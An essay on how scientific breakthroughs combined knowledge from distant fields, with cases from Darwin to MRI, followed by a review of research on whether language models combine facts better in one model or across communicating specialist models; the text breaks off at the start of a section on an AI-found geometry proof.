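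Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows at best by a fixed amount. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but only 5 times as much food, so starvation would limit the population. According to *Darwin's Precursors and Influences* (Wilkins, 1996), Malthus concluded that relief for the poor would only increase their numbers. Darwin applied the argument to nature. He saw that more animals are born than can survive, so one with a slight advantage, such as a thicker coat, may live longer and leave more offspring (American Museum of Natural History, *A Theory by Which to Work*).

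Darwin took only one concept from Malthus. *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* describes historians who credit Malthus with the idea of geometric population growth but not with the idea of selection. Malthus wrote for general readers, so Darwin needed no training in political economy to understand him, and a one-sentence message could have given him the concept. But political economists had no reason to send one, since they didn't know what problem he was working on.

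Many people had read Malthus in the previous forty years without thinking of natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached the theory independently in 1858, had also read him and had spent years collecting animals in the tropics. This suggests that fewer people had the necessary knowledge of nature than had read Malthus.

Darwin began his *Recollections of the Development of my mind & character* in 1876, nearly 38 years after the insight he describes there. Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* notes that he got the month wrong and may have misremembered how suddenly it came to him.

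### Boolean algebra in switching circuits

Claude Shannon borrowed an entire formal system, Boolean algebra, and applied it to electrical switches. The mathematician George Boole developed this algebra in the nineteenth century. It treats logic as arithmetic with two values, true and false. Shannon learned about it while studying electrical engineering at the University of Michigan, and *The Elegant Philosophy of Ones and Zeros* (Havey, 2022) traces his idea to a single elective class. In his 1937 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Shannon showed that switches, which are either open or closed, follow the same rules as statements that are either true or false.

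Suppose a lamp should light when switches X and Y are both closed, or when X and Z are both closed. In modern notation, multiplication means "and" and addition means "or":

XY + XZ = X(Y + Z)

The left side describes a circuit with four switch contacts and the right side one with three. The algebra guarantees that they behave identically, so an engineer can build the cheaper one. A telephone exchange had thousands of such contacts.

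Shannon probably exaggerated when he later said that nobody else happened to be familiar with both fields. According to Fandom's *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, a wiki page and so a weak source, he cited earlier work on switching circuits by the Japanese engineer Akira Nakashima. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest had also suggested using Boolean algebra to design telephone exchanges in 1910, but in a Russian book review that few American engineers would have seen.

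A message could have been enough here too. The basic rules of logic fit on a page, and an engineer who received them could check them against a real circuit. Shannon had to know engineering well, but he could start with an undergraduate's knowledge of logic.

### X-rays and the structure of DNA

The discovery of DNA's structure required a technique from physics and people who could interpret its results. In X-ray crystallography, researchers send X-rays through a crystal or fibre and use the pattern of scattered rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist who had used X-rays to study carbon, began applying them to DNA at King's College London in 1951. Her measurements fitted a helix that repeats every 34 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), with its units stacked 3.4 ångströms apart, so each turn contains ten units.

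James Watson, a biologist, and Francis Crick, who had trained in physics, were building models of DNA in Cambridge. In November 1951 Watson attended a lecture by Franklin, but he knew little crystallography and misremembered how much water her samples contained. He and Crick then built a three-chain model, which Franklin quickly saw was wrong.

In February 1953 Crick read a report containing Franklin's measurements, which a colleague had passed on without her knowledge. He inferred from the symmetry she reported that DNA's chains run in opposite directions. He recognised what the symmetry meant because he had seen it in the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate. The specialist report helped, but only once it reached someone who knew enough crystallography to use it.

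Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* attributes Crick's success to concepts from physics rather than mastery of biochemical techniques. The physicist John Hopfield was more sceptical. In a 2014 essay, reprinted in Fudan University's *John J. Hopfield talking about his research experience* (2024), he found nothing in the major biological papers of Crick and similar scientists that marked them as physicists. Crick's crystallography, most of which he learned after leaving physics, may have mattered more than a physicist's general outlook.

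### Spin glasses and memory

In 1982, Hopfield used a model of magnets to show how a network of nerve cells could store memories. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) explains that the model came from research on spin glasses, alloys such as iron in gold. Each magnetic atom has a "spin" that can point up or down. Some pairs of spins have less energy when they point in the same direction, and others when they point in opposite directions. No arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy, so the alloy can settle into many different low-energy states.

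Hopfield replaced the spins with neurons that either fire or rest, and made each memory a low-energy state. In the version of his model described by Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, each neuron s has the value +1 or −1, and J is the strength of the connection between two neurons. The network's energy is:

E = −½ Σ J(i, j) × s(i) × s(j)

To store one pattern, the modeller sets the connection strength J between each pair of neurons to +1 if they have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. Suppose four neurons store (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the network starts with a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, +1). The last neuron receives an input of −1 from each of the other three, for a total of −3, so it switches to −1 and restores the pattern. The energy falls from 0 to −6. A network can store several patterns if the modeller adds together the connection strengths for each one. Hopfield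 estimated that it can hold up to about 15 patterns for every 100 neurons.

The method requires each connection to have the same strength in both directions. This is biologically unrealistic, but it guarantees that the energy never rises, so the network settles into a stable state.

The comparison between neurons and magnets predates Hopfield's model. *Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) describes a 1954 paper in which B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley made it in general terms, as well as related work from 1960. These earlier attempts did not produce a workable model of memory, so the comparison alone was not enough. Hopfield's own first attempt, which used rules from the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, also failed. Physics was not the only route to such models, since Sompolinsky notes that Shun-ichi Amari, Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen had already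 studied networks for associative memory.

Hopfield learned neuroscience mainly at twice-yearly meetings, where he sat beside experts who explained what was going on. In his essay he credits the 1982 paper to his knowledge of spin glasses, the computers at Caltech and "a little neurobiology". Bialek thinks that only someone with "intimate knowledge of the facts" could have chosen so well which ones to ignore. Hopfield may have been modest about how much biology he knew, since by 1982 he had worked on biological molecules for over a decade. He said in an interview, *John J. Hopfield*, that physicists who enter biology have to know enough of it for "the whole thing" to make sense.

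One of his earlier results shows how that knowledge helped. Using methods from solid-state physics, he estimated that cells making proteins would confuse two similar amino acids about once in 50 times. The measured rate was about once in 3,000. Hopfield eventually concluded that both figures were right, because cells check their choice a second time:

(1/50) × (1/50) = 1/2,500

The physics alone had given the wrong answer about proteins. He made the discovery because he knew the experimental figure and took the discrepancy seriously.

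### Magnetic resonance in medicine

Physicists first detected nuclear magnetic resonance in ordinary matter in the 1940s, and chemists then used it to study molecules. In a magnetic field, hydrogen nuclei respond to radio waves at a frequency proportional to the field's strength, about 42.58 megahertz per tesla. In 1971 the physician Raymond Damadian reported that tumours taken from rats gave longer-lasting signals than healthy tissue. But in a uniform field all the hydrogen in water responds at nearly the same frequency, so the signal doesn't show where in a body it came from.

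Paul Lauterbur, a chemist who specialised in magnetic resonance, saw another researcher repeat such measurements that year. He realised that he could locate the signals by making the field slightly stronger on one side. If the field rises by 0.01 tesla per metre, two points a centimetre apart differ by 0.0001 tesla, and their frequencies differ by:

42,580,000 × 0.0001 = 4,258 hertz

A receiver can easily separate these signals. Lauterbur repeated the measurement with the field sloping in other directions and combined the results into an image, which he published in 1973. The physicist Peter Mansfield developed a related method independently and later made imaging much faster.

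To develop magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), Lauterbur needed deep knowledge of magnetic resonance but very little knowledge of medicine. A physician could have told him in one message that diseased tissue gives a different signal and that doctors need to know where it is. Turning the technique into a useful scanner took much more collaboration between physicists, engineers and doctors.

A later advance depended on more detailed knowledge of both subjects. According to Hopfield's essay, Seiji Ogawa combined expertise in magnetic resonance and haemoglobin to invent functional imaging, which shows activity in the brain. The method works because haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it gives up oxygen. Ogawa had studied haemoglobin with magnetic resonance about twenty years earlier, in the same Bell Labs group as Hopfield.

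### Templates that move between fields

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls an equation or method that scientists can use on problems in many fields a computational template. Newton's second law, F = ma, becomes such a template once someone specifies the force. For a spring, the force is −kx, where x is how far the spring has stretched and k is its stiffness:

−kx = ma

The same form describes many other things that oscillate. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, argues that scientists can justify using a template in a new field by checking its construction assumptions, without needing an analogy. These assumptions are the conditions from which the template's equations can be derived.

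The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall:

- Prey multiply at a constant rate when there are no predators.
- Predators die off at a constant rate when there are no prey.
- The growth rate of the prey falls in proportion to the number of predators.
- The death rate of the predators falls in proportion to the number of prey.

The economist Richard Goodwin saw a resemblance between this cycle and the conflict between workers and employers. High employment raises wages, which reduces profits and investment, so employment falls again. But he built his equations from economic assumptions rather than copying the equations for animal populations.

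Humphreys concludes that a scientist who uses a template needs to know only their own field. An economist can use a mathematical tool from evolutionary biology without knowing any biology. This would favour linked specialist systems, because a shared library could list each template with its assumptions, and each specialist could check whether those assumptions hold in its own field.

Knuuttila and Loettgers think that a general idea has to cross between fields along with the mathematics. They call the equations and the idea that makes sense of them a model template. For spin models, the idea is cooperative behaviour, in which many simple parts produce a pattern by interacting. Hopfield had to see memory as cooperative behaviour before he could use the equations. Physicists were still arguing about how to solve the spin-glass model, so he did not choose it simply because it was easy to solve.

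Humphreys explains well how to justify a transfer, but Knuuttila and Loettgers better explain why anyone would attempt one. Humphreys accepts that identifying the assumptions takes considerable creativity. He also thinks that experimental skill rarely transfers, because it depends too much on the details of one field. This fits the history of DNA, where Watson knew too little about Franklin's technique to use her lecture.

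### When a template doesn't fit

Catastrophe theory shows what can happen when scientists borrow a template without checking its assumptions. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to classify the ways in which a gradual change can cause a sudden jump. One of its simplest equations is:

x³ − ax − b = 0

Here x is the system's behaviour, and a and b are conditions that affect it. If a is 3, the system has two stable states whenever b is between −2 and 2. As b rises slowly, x rises gradually to −1, then jumps to 2 when b passes 2. The system then stays in its new state even if b drops back below 2, and leaves it only when b falls below −2.

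Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the equation to a dog that suddenly switches between fleeing and attacking as its fear and rage change. He and others also applied the theory to stock market crashes and prison riots. In a severe 1977 critique of such work, the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued that many of the models relied on unjustified assumptions, put numbers on vague quantities and made few testable predictions. Enthusiasm for these applications soon faded, though some economists later argued that their field had abandoned the theory too completely.

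Thom's mathematics was sound. Physicists still use it in optics to describe the bright curves that light forms at the bottom of a cup, which they can derive from the laws of light. Nobody had comparable laws for prison riots, so a sudden jump was weak evidence that Thom's equation applied. Humphreys has a similar worry about a popular model of the World Wide Web, in which sites gain links in proportion to the number they already have. Other processes could produce the same overall pattern.

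### A breakthrough largely within chemistry

Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, while writing a chemistry textbook. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. Where no known element fitted, he left a gap and predicted the properties of the missing element.

One gap lay between silicon (atomic weight 28) and tin (118) in one direction, and between arsenic (75) and another missing element (which he put at 68) in the other. The average of its four neighbours is:

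(28 + 118 + 75 + 68) / 4 = 72.25

Mendeleev predicted a weight of 72. Chemists discovered germanium in 1886, and its modern atomic weight is 72.6.

Mendeleev's sources were mostly chemical, including the more consistent atomic weights that chemists had begun to adopt after a congress in 1860. He named the missing elements with Sanskrit prefixes, and according to a popular story he got the idea for the periodic table from card games, but neither helps explain why his predictions were right. Physics did contribute an instrument, the spectroscope, which chemists used to discover several elements, including one he had predicted. But physics is a neighbouring field, so this transfer was much less distant than the ones that made Darwin and Hopfield famous.

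### Why famous successes mislead

The five successful transfers can't show how often joining distant fields works, because people remember them for having worked. The five stories would be the same whether scientists had made ten such attempts, a success rate of 50%, or ten thousand, a rate of 0.05%.

*The genius of the amateur* lists successful outsiders, including a draper who discovered bacteria and a musician who discovered Uranus, but doesn't count the drapers and musicians who had worthless scientific theories. It also cites statistical research, which is better evidence, although studies of published papers miss many failures too.

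Historians can sometimes recover part of the missing record of failed attempts. At least two attempts to model the brain as a magnet achieved little before Hopfield's succeeded, but nobody knows how many others physicists abandoned without publishing. The cases of Mendeleev and catastrophe theory show that a distant source is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breakthrough, but adding them still doesn't give a success rate, because they are famous too.

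Choosing famous cases can also distort how much knowledge a transfer seems to need. If a thousand people who know a little about another field try to borrow from it and one succeeds, that person's story makes a little knowledge look like enough, even though the other 999 might have done better if they had known more.

### How much each side had to know

| Case | What crossed | Who understood both fields | How they came to | Would a message have been enough? |
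|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin and Malthus | A concept | Darwin, who knew nature far better than economics | General reading | Yes, if someone had known to send it |
| Shannon's circuits | A formal system | Shannon | An undergraduate class in logic | Probably, for an engineer who tested it |
| Structure of DNA | An instrument and its data | Crick in part, with help from partners | Doctoral research and collaboration | Only for someone who could interpret the data |
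| Hopfield's memory model | A mathematical model | Hopfield, who knew physics best | Years of work in biology and meetings with neuroscientists | Probably not, since earlier suggestions achieved little |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | A technique | Lauterbur, who needed little medicine | Seeing measurements on animal tissue | For the basic idea, but not for a useful scanner |
| Periodic table | Nothing essential from a distant field | No one needed to | Not applicable | Not applicable |
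| Catastrophe theory in social science | A mathematical model | Few people, if any | Mathematicians looked for applications | No, since the assumptions were in doubt |

In each of the five successful transfers, somebody knew at least one of the fields deeply. Hopfield and Lauterbur were experts in the field they drew on rather than the field with the problem. Deep knowledge of one field was not enough, because Zeeman was an excellent mathematician and his social models still disappointed.

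What someone needed to know about the other field depended on what crossed. A general reader's knowledge was enough to use Malthus's concept, and a student's was enough to use Boolean algebra. Using Franklin's data required technical training. Applying a mathematical model required knowing which facts about the new field could safely be left out.

A program with broad but shallow knowledge might therefore have suggested Malthus to Darwin or Boolean algebra to a circuit designer, and let the specialist work out the rest. It would have had more trouble reproducing Hopfield's work, which assumed that connections between neurons are equally strong in both directions. This was biologically wrong, but the mathematics depended on it. A neuroscientist asked to check only that assumption would probably have rejected it, and a physicist could not have judged whether the simplified model was still relevant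 to memory in the brain.

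## Whether knowledge must sit in one model to be combined

A developer who wanted an AI to repeat Hopfield's work on memory could train one model on both physics and neuroscience, or train a specialist in each and let the two exchange messages. The single model would store both fields in the same weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Each specialist would learn about the other field only from the other's messages. The single model looks better suited to combining knowledge, although a network can hold two facts without being able to use them together.

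### How a model could join two facts

Researchers study this with two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing (all invented names). A language model passes text through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer immediately, it has to retrieve "Hay" from "Russ" in one layer and "Showing" from "Hay" in a later one. If the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, the computation has already passed that layer by the time "Hay" is available.

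Writing out the steps avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", that sentence enters at the first layer like any other text, and the model only has to retrieve Hay's birthplace.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared the two routes. They trained four existing models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 invented couples, wording each fact in 30 ways. The training also included the two-step question and its answer for 450 of the couples, so that the models could learn the skill. They then tested the models on the other 243. All four models recalled the single facts. They did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

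The order of storage can't be the whole explanation. If facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed. They suspect that a model represents "Hay" in one form when it is about to produce the name and in another when it reads it, so the output of the first lookup is a poor input for the second.

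The models could sometimes answer directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. But people usually put two facts in one document because they already know the facts are related. Nobody has yet put together the facts behind an undiscovered connection, such as those in Swanson's linked literatures.

The results were better when one of the two facts came from the model's original training. In this version, a model was trained on the favourite programming language of a fictional person and then asked, for example, who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions directly. It could recall only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it had both facts.

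In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave them full control over the training data. The models recalled 97% of single facts but scored only about 1% on two-step questions about people who had appeared only in plain biographies. For people who had also appeared in sentences combining two facts, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend, the best scores on new questions were 76% and 78%, depending on the type of model. Even for these people, the models failed on three-step questions.

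Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see an item in combined contexts before it can combine facts about that item. This would also explain the 20% result, since real programming languages appear in many such contexts and the invented couples did not. If so, a model may find undiscovered connections through a familiar concept, such as Swanson's "blood viscosity", more easily than the experiments with invented people suggest. The largest model in the study had 774 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards.

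### What larger and newer models do

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, some with trillions of parameters, on questions that require combining facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Written reasoning was switched off. They report detailed results for three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, and only for questions where the model knew every fact separately. From memory, these three answered 37% to 64% of questions that needed two facts and at most 12% of those that needed four. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, all three answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact ones, but Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% with four facts and 29% with six.

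The scores from memory are probably too high as a measure of how well models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed any question whose start and end were directly linked in their database, but many web pages mention *Jaws* and 1946 in the same paragraph, so a model might have learned that association without combining two facts.

Size and training clearly matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a lower starting point for models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

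The weakness may come from how training stores facts, in which case developers could repair it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a method for editing facts in a model so that, when the model infers the linking item, it represents that item internally much as it does when reading it. Models edited this way correctly answered 71% of two-step questions that depended on the changed facts, compared with 18% to 36% for methods that left the old item in place in about half of the relevant layers.

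Current models normally write down intermediate steps, but all these experiments prevent them from doing so. For a question someone has asked, the limitation therefore matters much less than the low scores suggest. It matters more for connections nobody has asked about, because the model has no reason to write down the first step. Branwen's daydreaming loop would partly get around this by putting both facts in the prompt, where models combine them best.

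### Patterns spread over many documents

A discovery may depend on hundreds of observations rather than two facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could find a pattern that no single training document stated. In one of its five tasks, a model learned only the distances from an unnamed city to various known cities. When asked afterwards which city it was, the model could answer "Paris" without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complicated. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models could similarly use facts from earlier training documents to explain examples they saw later.

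This is better evidence for putting knowledge in one model than the two-step questions are. If ten specialists had each seen a tenth of the distances, each would have had only a vague idea of the city's location, and they would have had to share their measurements to identify it. But every document used the same label for the unnamed city, which was a strong hint that papers from distant fields rarely provide about their common subject.

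### A shared workspace inside one model

The case for a single model would be stronger if it encoded its knowledge of different fields in a shared internal representation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, reports something like this in Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to use a given word later, for each word in its vocabulary.

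Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds its pattern in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The linking concept therefore often helped determine the answer.

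One pattern can also serve several tasks. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), after the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model could do almost no multi-step reasoning but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts.

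In the example most relevant to science, a model was given the raw letters of a protein sequence, and the lens found words for the protein's biological function. A general model can thus turn a sequence into a concept that it could combine with its knowledge of medicine, whereas a program that predicts protein shapes returns only a shape.

The Jacobian lens mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would have trouble with "chirped pulse amplification". *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found far less of this sharing in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, a simpler lens identified the linking item for 78% of facts when the text stated it, but for at most 0.1% when the model had to infer it. Either the larger Claude models do more of this sharing or the simpler lens misses what the Jacobian lens detects. The questions in the July study also specified both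 steps, so the results show how a model can combine concepts but not whether it would find the combination on its own.

### Whether separate models come to agree

Knowledge from specialist models might be combined without putting it all in one model if the specialists developed similar representations on their own. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. If the hypothesis is right, a fairly simple translation between two specialists' representations might be enough to connect them.

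Researchers can measure agreement between an image model and a language model by comparing neighbours. They give the image model 1,000 photographs and the language model the matching captions. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then do the same for the captions with the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that match, so four out of ten gives 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher against image models, though the highest scores were only about 0.16.

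Model stitching is a more practical test, in which a researcher joins the front half of one trained network to the back half of another and trains only a small connecting layer. If the combined network still works, the back half can use what the front half produces. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak found in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that image networks trained by quite different methods could be stitched with little loss of accuracy. However, these networks had all learned from similar photographs.

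Critics doubt how much of the measured agreement is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size alone. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs and measured the scores again. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

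Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may remove genuine agreement when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the reasoning that followed. Untrained networks with random weights looked even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from the shared design.

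*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that even when two models really agree, they may have picked up the same accidental correlations rather than the same facts about the world.

Agreement about which items are neighbours might be enough to link specialised models, by suggesting that a concept in one corresponds to a concept in another. But all these measures require both models to process the same items, or items that someone has already matched, such as photographs and captions. A protein predictor and a weather model have no inputs in common. Someone would have to decide which proteins correspond to which storms before comparing the models' neighbours, and the similarity scores provide no way to decide this.

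### Whether training in one field helps in another

Breadth could also help if training on one science made a model better at another. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested this with materials science and genomics. They focused mainly on facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which they call monofacts. If many things in a sample have occurred only once, many more have probably not occurred yet. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the catch, she can estimate that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught yet.

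In the materials task, the model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure with its composition hidden, and had to propose the formula. It succeeded if it named a material that had entered a public database only after its training data ended. A monofact here was a combination of elements that appeared once in the training set. The researchers trained an open general model, gpt-oss-20b, on sets of equal size. With 16 attempts per material, it found 21.3% of the materials when none of the training examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all of them were.

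The researchers then added genomics data. A model trained on both subjects generally found more materials as the share of monofacts in the genomics data rose, though not at every step. At the highest share, it slightly outperformed a model trained on materials alone. A model trained on genomics without the materials data found far fewer materials, and the share of genomics monofacts did not affect how many it found.

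This result modestly supports adding breadth to depth, but counts against using breadth instead. The mixed model also had twice as many training examples in that stage as the model trained on materials alone, which could account for its small lead. Nothing suggests that the model used a fact about DNA to find a material, so the result isn't evidence of the kind of recombination discussed here. The genomics data may simply have made the model more likely to propose candidates absent from its training data.

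That willingness also produces false proposals. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if a fraction γ of a model's plausible new proposals are true, it produces γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal of the same kind. At γ = 0.5 that is one discovery for every false proposal, and at γ = 0.1 it is one for every nine. More ambitious proposals therefore need more testing, regardless of the model's training data.

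### General and specialist models on the same tests

The results of direct comparisons between general and specialised models depend on the kind of task. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), got 90.2% from GPT-4 without extra medical training, by giving it well-chosen worked examples and combining several of its answers. But Med-PaLM 2 is also a broad model, so the result is better evidence about the value of extra medical training than about narrow systems.

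*Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Jablonka et al., 2024) reports that GPT-3, after extra training to predict the properties of molecules and materials, matched or beat purpose-built programs on many tasks, particularly when there were few measurements to learn from. Predicting a protein's shape is different, because AlphaFold has a design suited to the problem and learned from a large collection of known structures. There is little reason to train a general model to compete with AlphaFold when the model can run AlphaFold instead.

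These comparisons used models much weaker than those of 2026, so they don't show how large the gaps are now. They also tested each field separately. A general model could score lower than a specialist in every field and still be better at finding what two fields have in common.

### Three kinds of interface

Specialist models that don't share weights need an interface, and the simplest is text. One model writes out the relevant facts, and another takes them in through its prompt. The two-step experiments suggest that this works better than storing both facts in one model's weights, since models combined facts far more reliably from the prompt than from their weights. A single model that writes out its reasoning does much the same thing, because it can use the text it has already written in later steps. Most multi-agent laboratory systems also communicate in text.

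Text works well only if the sender can identify what to include and put it into words. The receiver must also be able to read it, so at least one general language model is usually involved.

In a tool call, a language model writes a request in a fixed format, and a program carries it out and returns the result. Qiao Jin and colleagues, in *GeneGPT* (2023), taught a language model to query public gene databases. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genomics questions, compared with 0.12 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers. The databases held the answers, so access to them helped far more than general or biomedical training. But the language model still had to work out which database to query, and a tool returns only what the model requests.

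The third kind of interface joins the internal layers of two models. Rachit Bansal and colleagues at Google described one such method, CALM, in *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024). It leaves the weights of both models unchanged and trains only new connections between some of their layers, so that the larger model can use the smaller one's internal representations. Joining a general model to a small one trained on rarely used languages improved the general model's results by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as translation into English. Joining it to a model trained on computer code improved its coding results by about 40% relative to those of the original general model.

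One of their experiments resembles combining two specialists. A small model had memorised the numbers that many arbitrary names stood for, and a larger one could do arithmetic. Each model alone scored below 1% on arithmetic using the names. Once joined, they scored about 84%, including on names absent from the examples used to train the connections. Knowledge in two sets of weights can therefore be combined without either model learning the other's specialty.

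However, training the connections requires examples of problems that need both models, so someone has to know beforehand that the two belong together. Both models also came from the same family and processed text, which probably made them easier to join than a protein predictor and a weather model would be.

### How much two specialists would have to say

Suppose two specialists each have a list of concepts and want to know whether any concept is on both. One might list everything that fish oil affects, and the other everything that affects Raynaud's. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, and it is part of communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question that neither can answer alone.

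Let the specialists share a numbered vocabulary of n concepts. Each writes a 1 next to the concepts on its list and a 0 next to the others. With four concepts, the lists might look like this:

| Concept | Fish oil | Raynaud's |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | 1 | 1 |
| Bone density | 0 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Blood fats | 1 | 0 |

The only row with two 1s is blood viscosity. The first specialist could send its whole column, which takes n bits, and the second could then reply with the answer. It turns out that no method does much better in the worst case. The argument has four steps:

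1. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. For each list S, imagine that the other specialist holds exactly the concepts missing from S. Nothing is shared, so the right answer is "no".
2. Suppose that two of these cases, starting from different lists S and T, produced exactly the same exchange of messages.
3. Each specialist's messages depend only on its own list and on what it has received. If one specialist held S and the other held everything missing from T, they would therefore produce the same exchange again and answer "no". The same goes for T and everything missing from S.
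4. But S and T differ, so one contains a concept that the other lacks, and at least one of these two mixtures does share a concept. The answer "no" would be wrong.

Each of the 2ⁿ cases therefore needs a different exchange, and distinguishing 2ⁿ exchanges takes at least n bits. Even if the specialists can use randomness and make occasional mistakes, the number of bits they need is still proportional to n.

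For a million concepts the cost is:

1,000,000 bits / 8 = 125,000 bytes, or 125 kilobytes

This is less data than many phone photographs contain, and a computer sends it in a fraction of a second. Two people reading it out at one mark per second would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. A specialist with only 300 relevant concepts could instead send a list of the concepts' numbers, at about 20 bits each, in 750 bytes.

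Human scientists can't compare everything they know in this way, so they depend on a chance remark or on one person having read both literatures. But at this rate, a thousand specialist models could compare all their lists with one another in about 62 gigabytes of messages, a trivial amount for a data centre. The amount of communication needed is therefore no reason to put all knowledge in one model.

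### The common vocabulary

The example works because both specialists already use each number for the same concept. If concept 57,312 is "blood viscosity" for one and "bone density" for the other, they will report a connection that doesn't exist. They will also miss a real connection if one lists "blood viscosity" and the other lists "resistance of blood to flow" under a different number.

Without a shared list, each of a million concepts in one field could correspond to any of a million in the other, giving a trillion possible matches. Somebody could compile a dictionary, as doctors and librarians have done for medical terms, but this is easiest for neighbouring fields, whose researchers already share many words, and hardest for the distant fields where a match would be most surprising.

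Many useful connections also depend on a shared relation rather than a shared noun. Radar and laser engineers both used the word "pulse", but cardiologists use it too, so the word alone doesn't identify the match. The relevant relation in Mourou's case was that the pulse damages the amplifier unless someone stretches it first. Detecting that match would require a vocabulary entry such as "spread a signal out before amplifying it", and whoever wrote the entry would already have had to see radar and lasers as instances of the same thing. Recognising this is most of the linking step, and it comes before the small exchange of bits.

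A general language model is one source of such a vocabulary. The patterns found by the Jacobian lens are roughly a numbered list of concepts that many parts of one model can write to and read from. Specialist models that communicate in text use human language as a similar list, which covers almost everything but is vague about details. The CALM connections learn a vocabulary specific to one pair of models, and each new pair needs another.

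The specialists' knowledge can therefore stay narrow as long as something broad has supplied the vocabulary. A developer could use a general model to build the vocabulary once and then run the comparisons without that model. This would work for connections between concepts the model had already described in common terms. When a field produces a new concept, as magnetic resonance did, somebody has to place it in the vocabulary before any other specialist can find it.

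## An AI proof that brought number theory into geometry

In May 2026 an AI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry with methods from algebraic number theory. This was the kind of connection Patel had asked about in 2023. Several mathematicians then described what they had tried, and their accounts give some idea of why people had missed the connection.

### Counting distances on a grid

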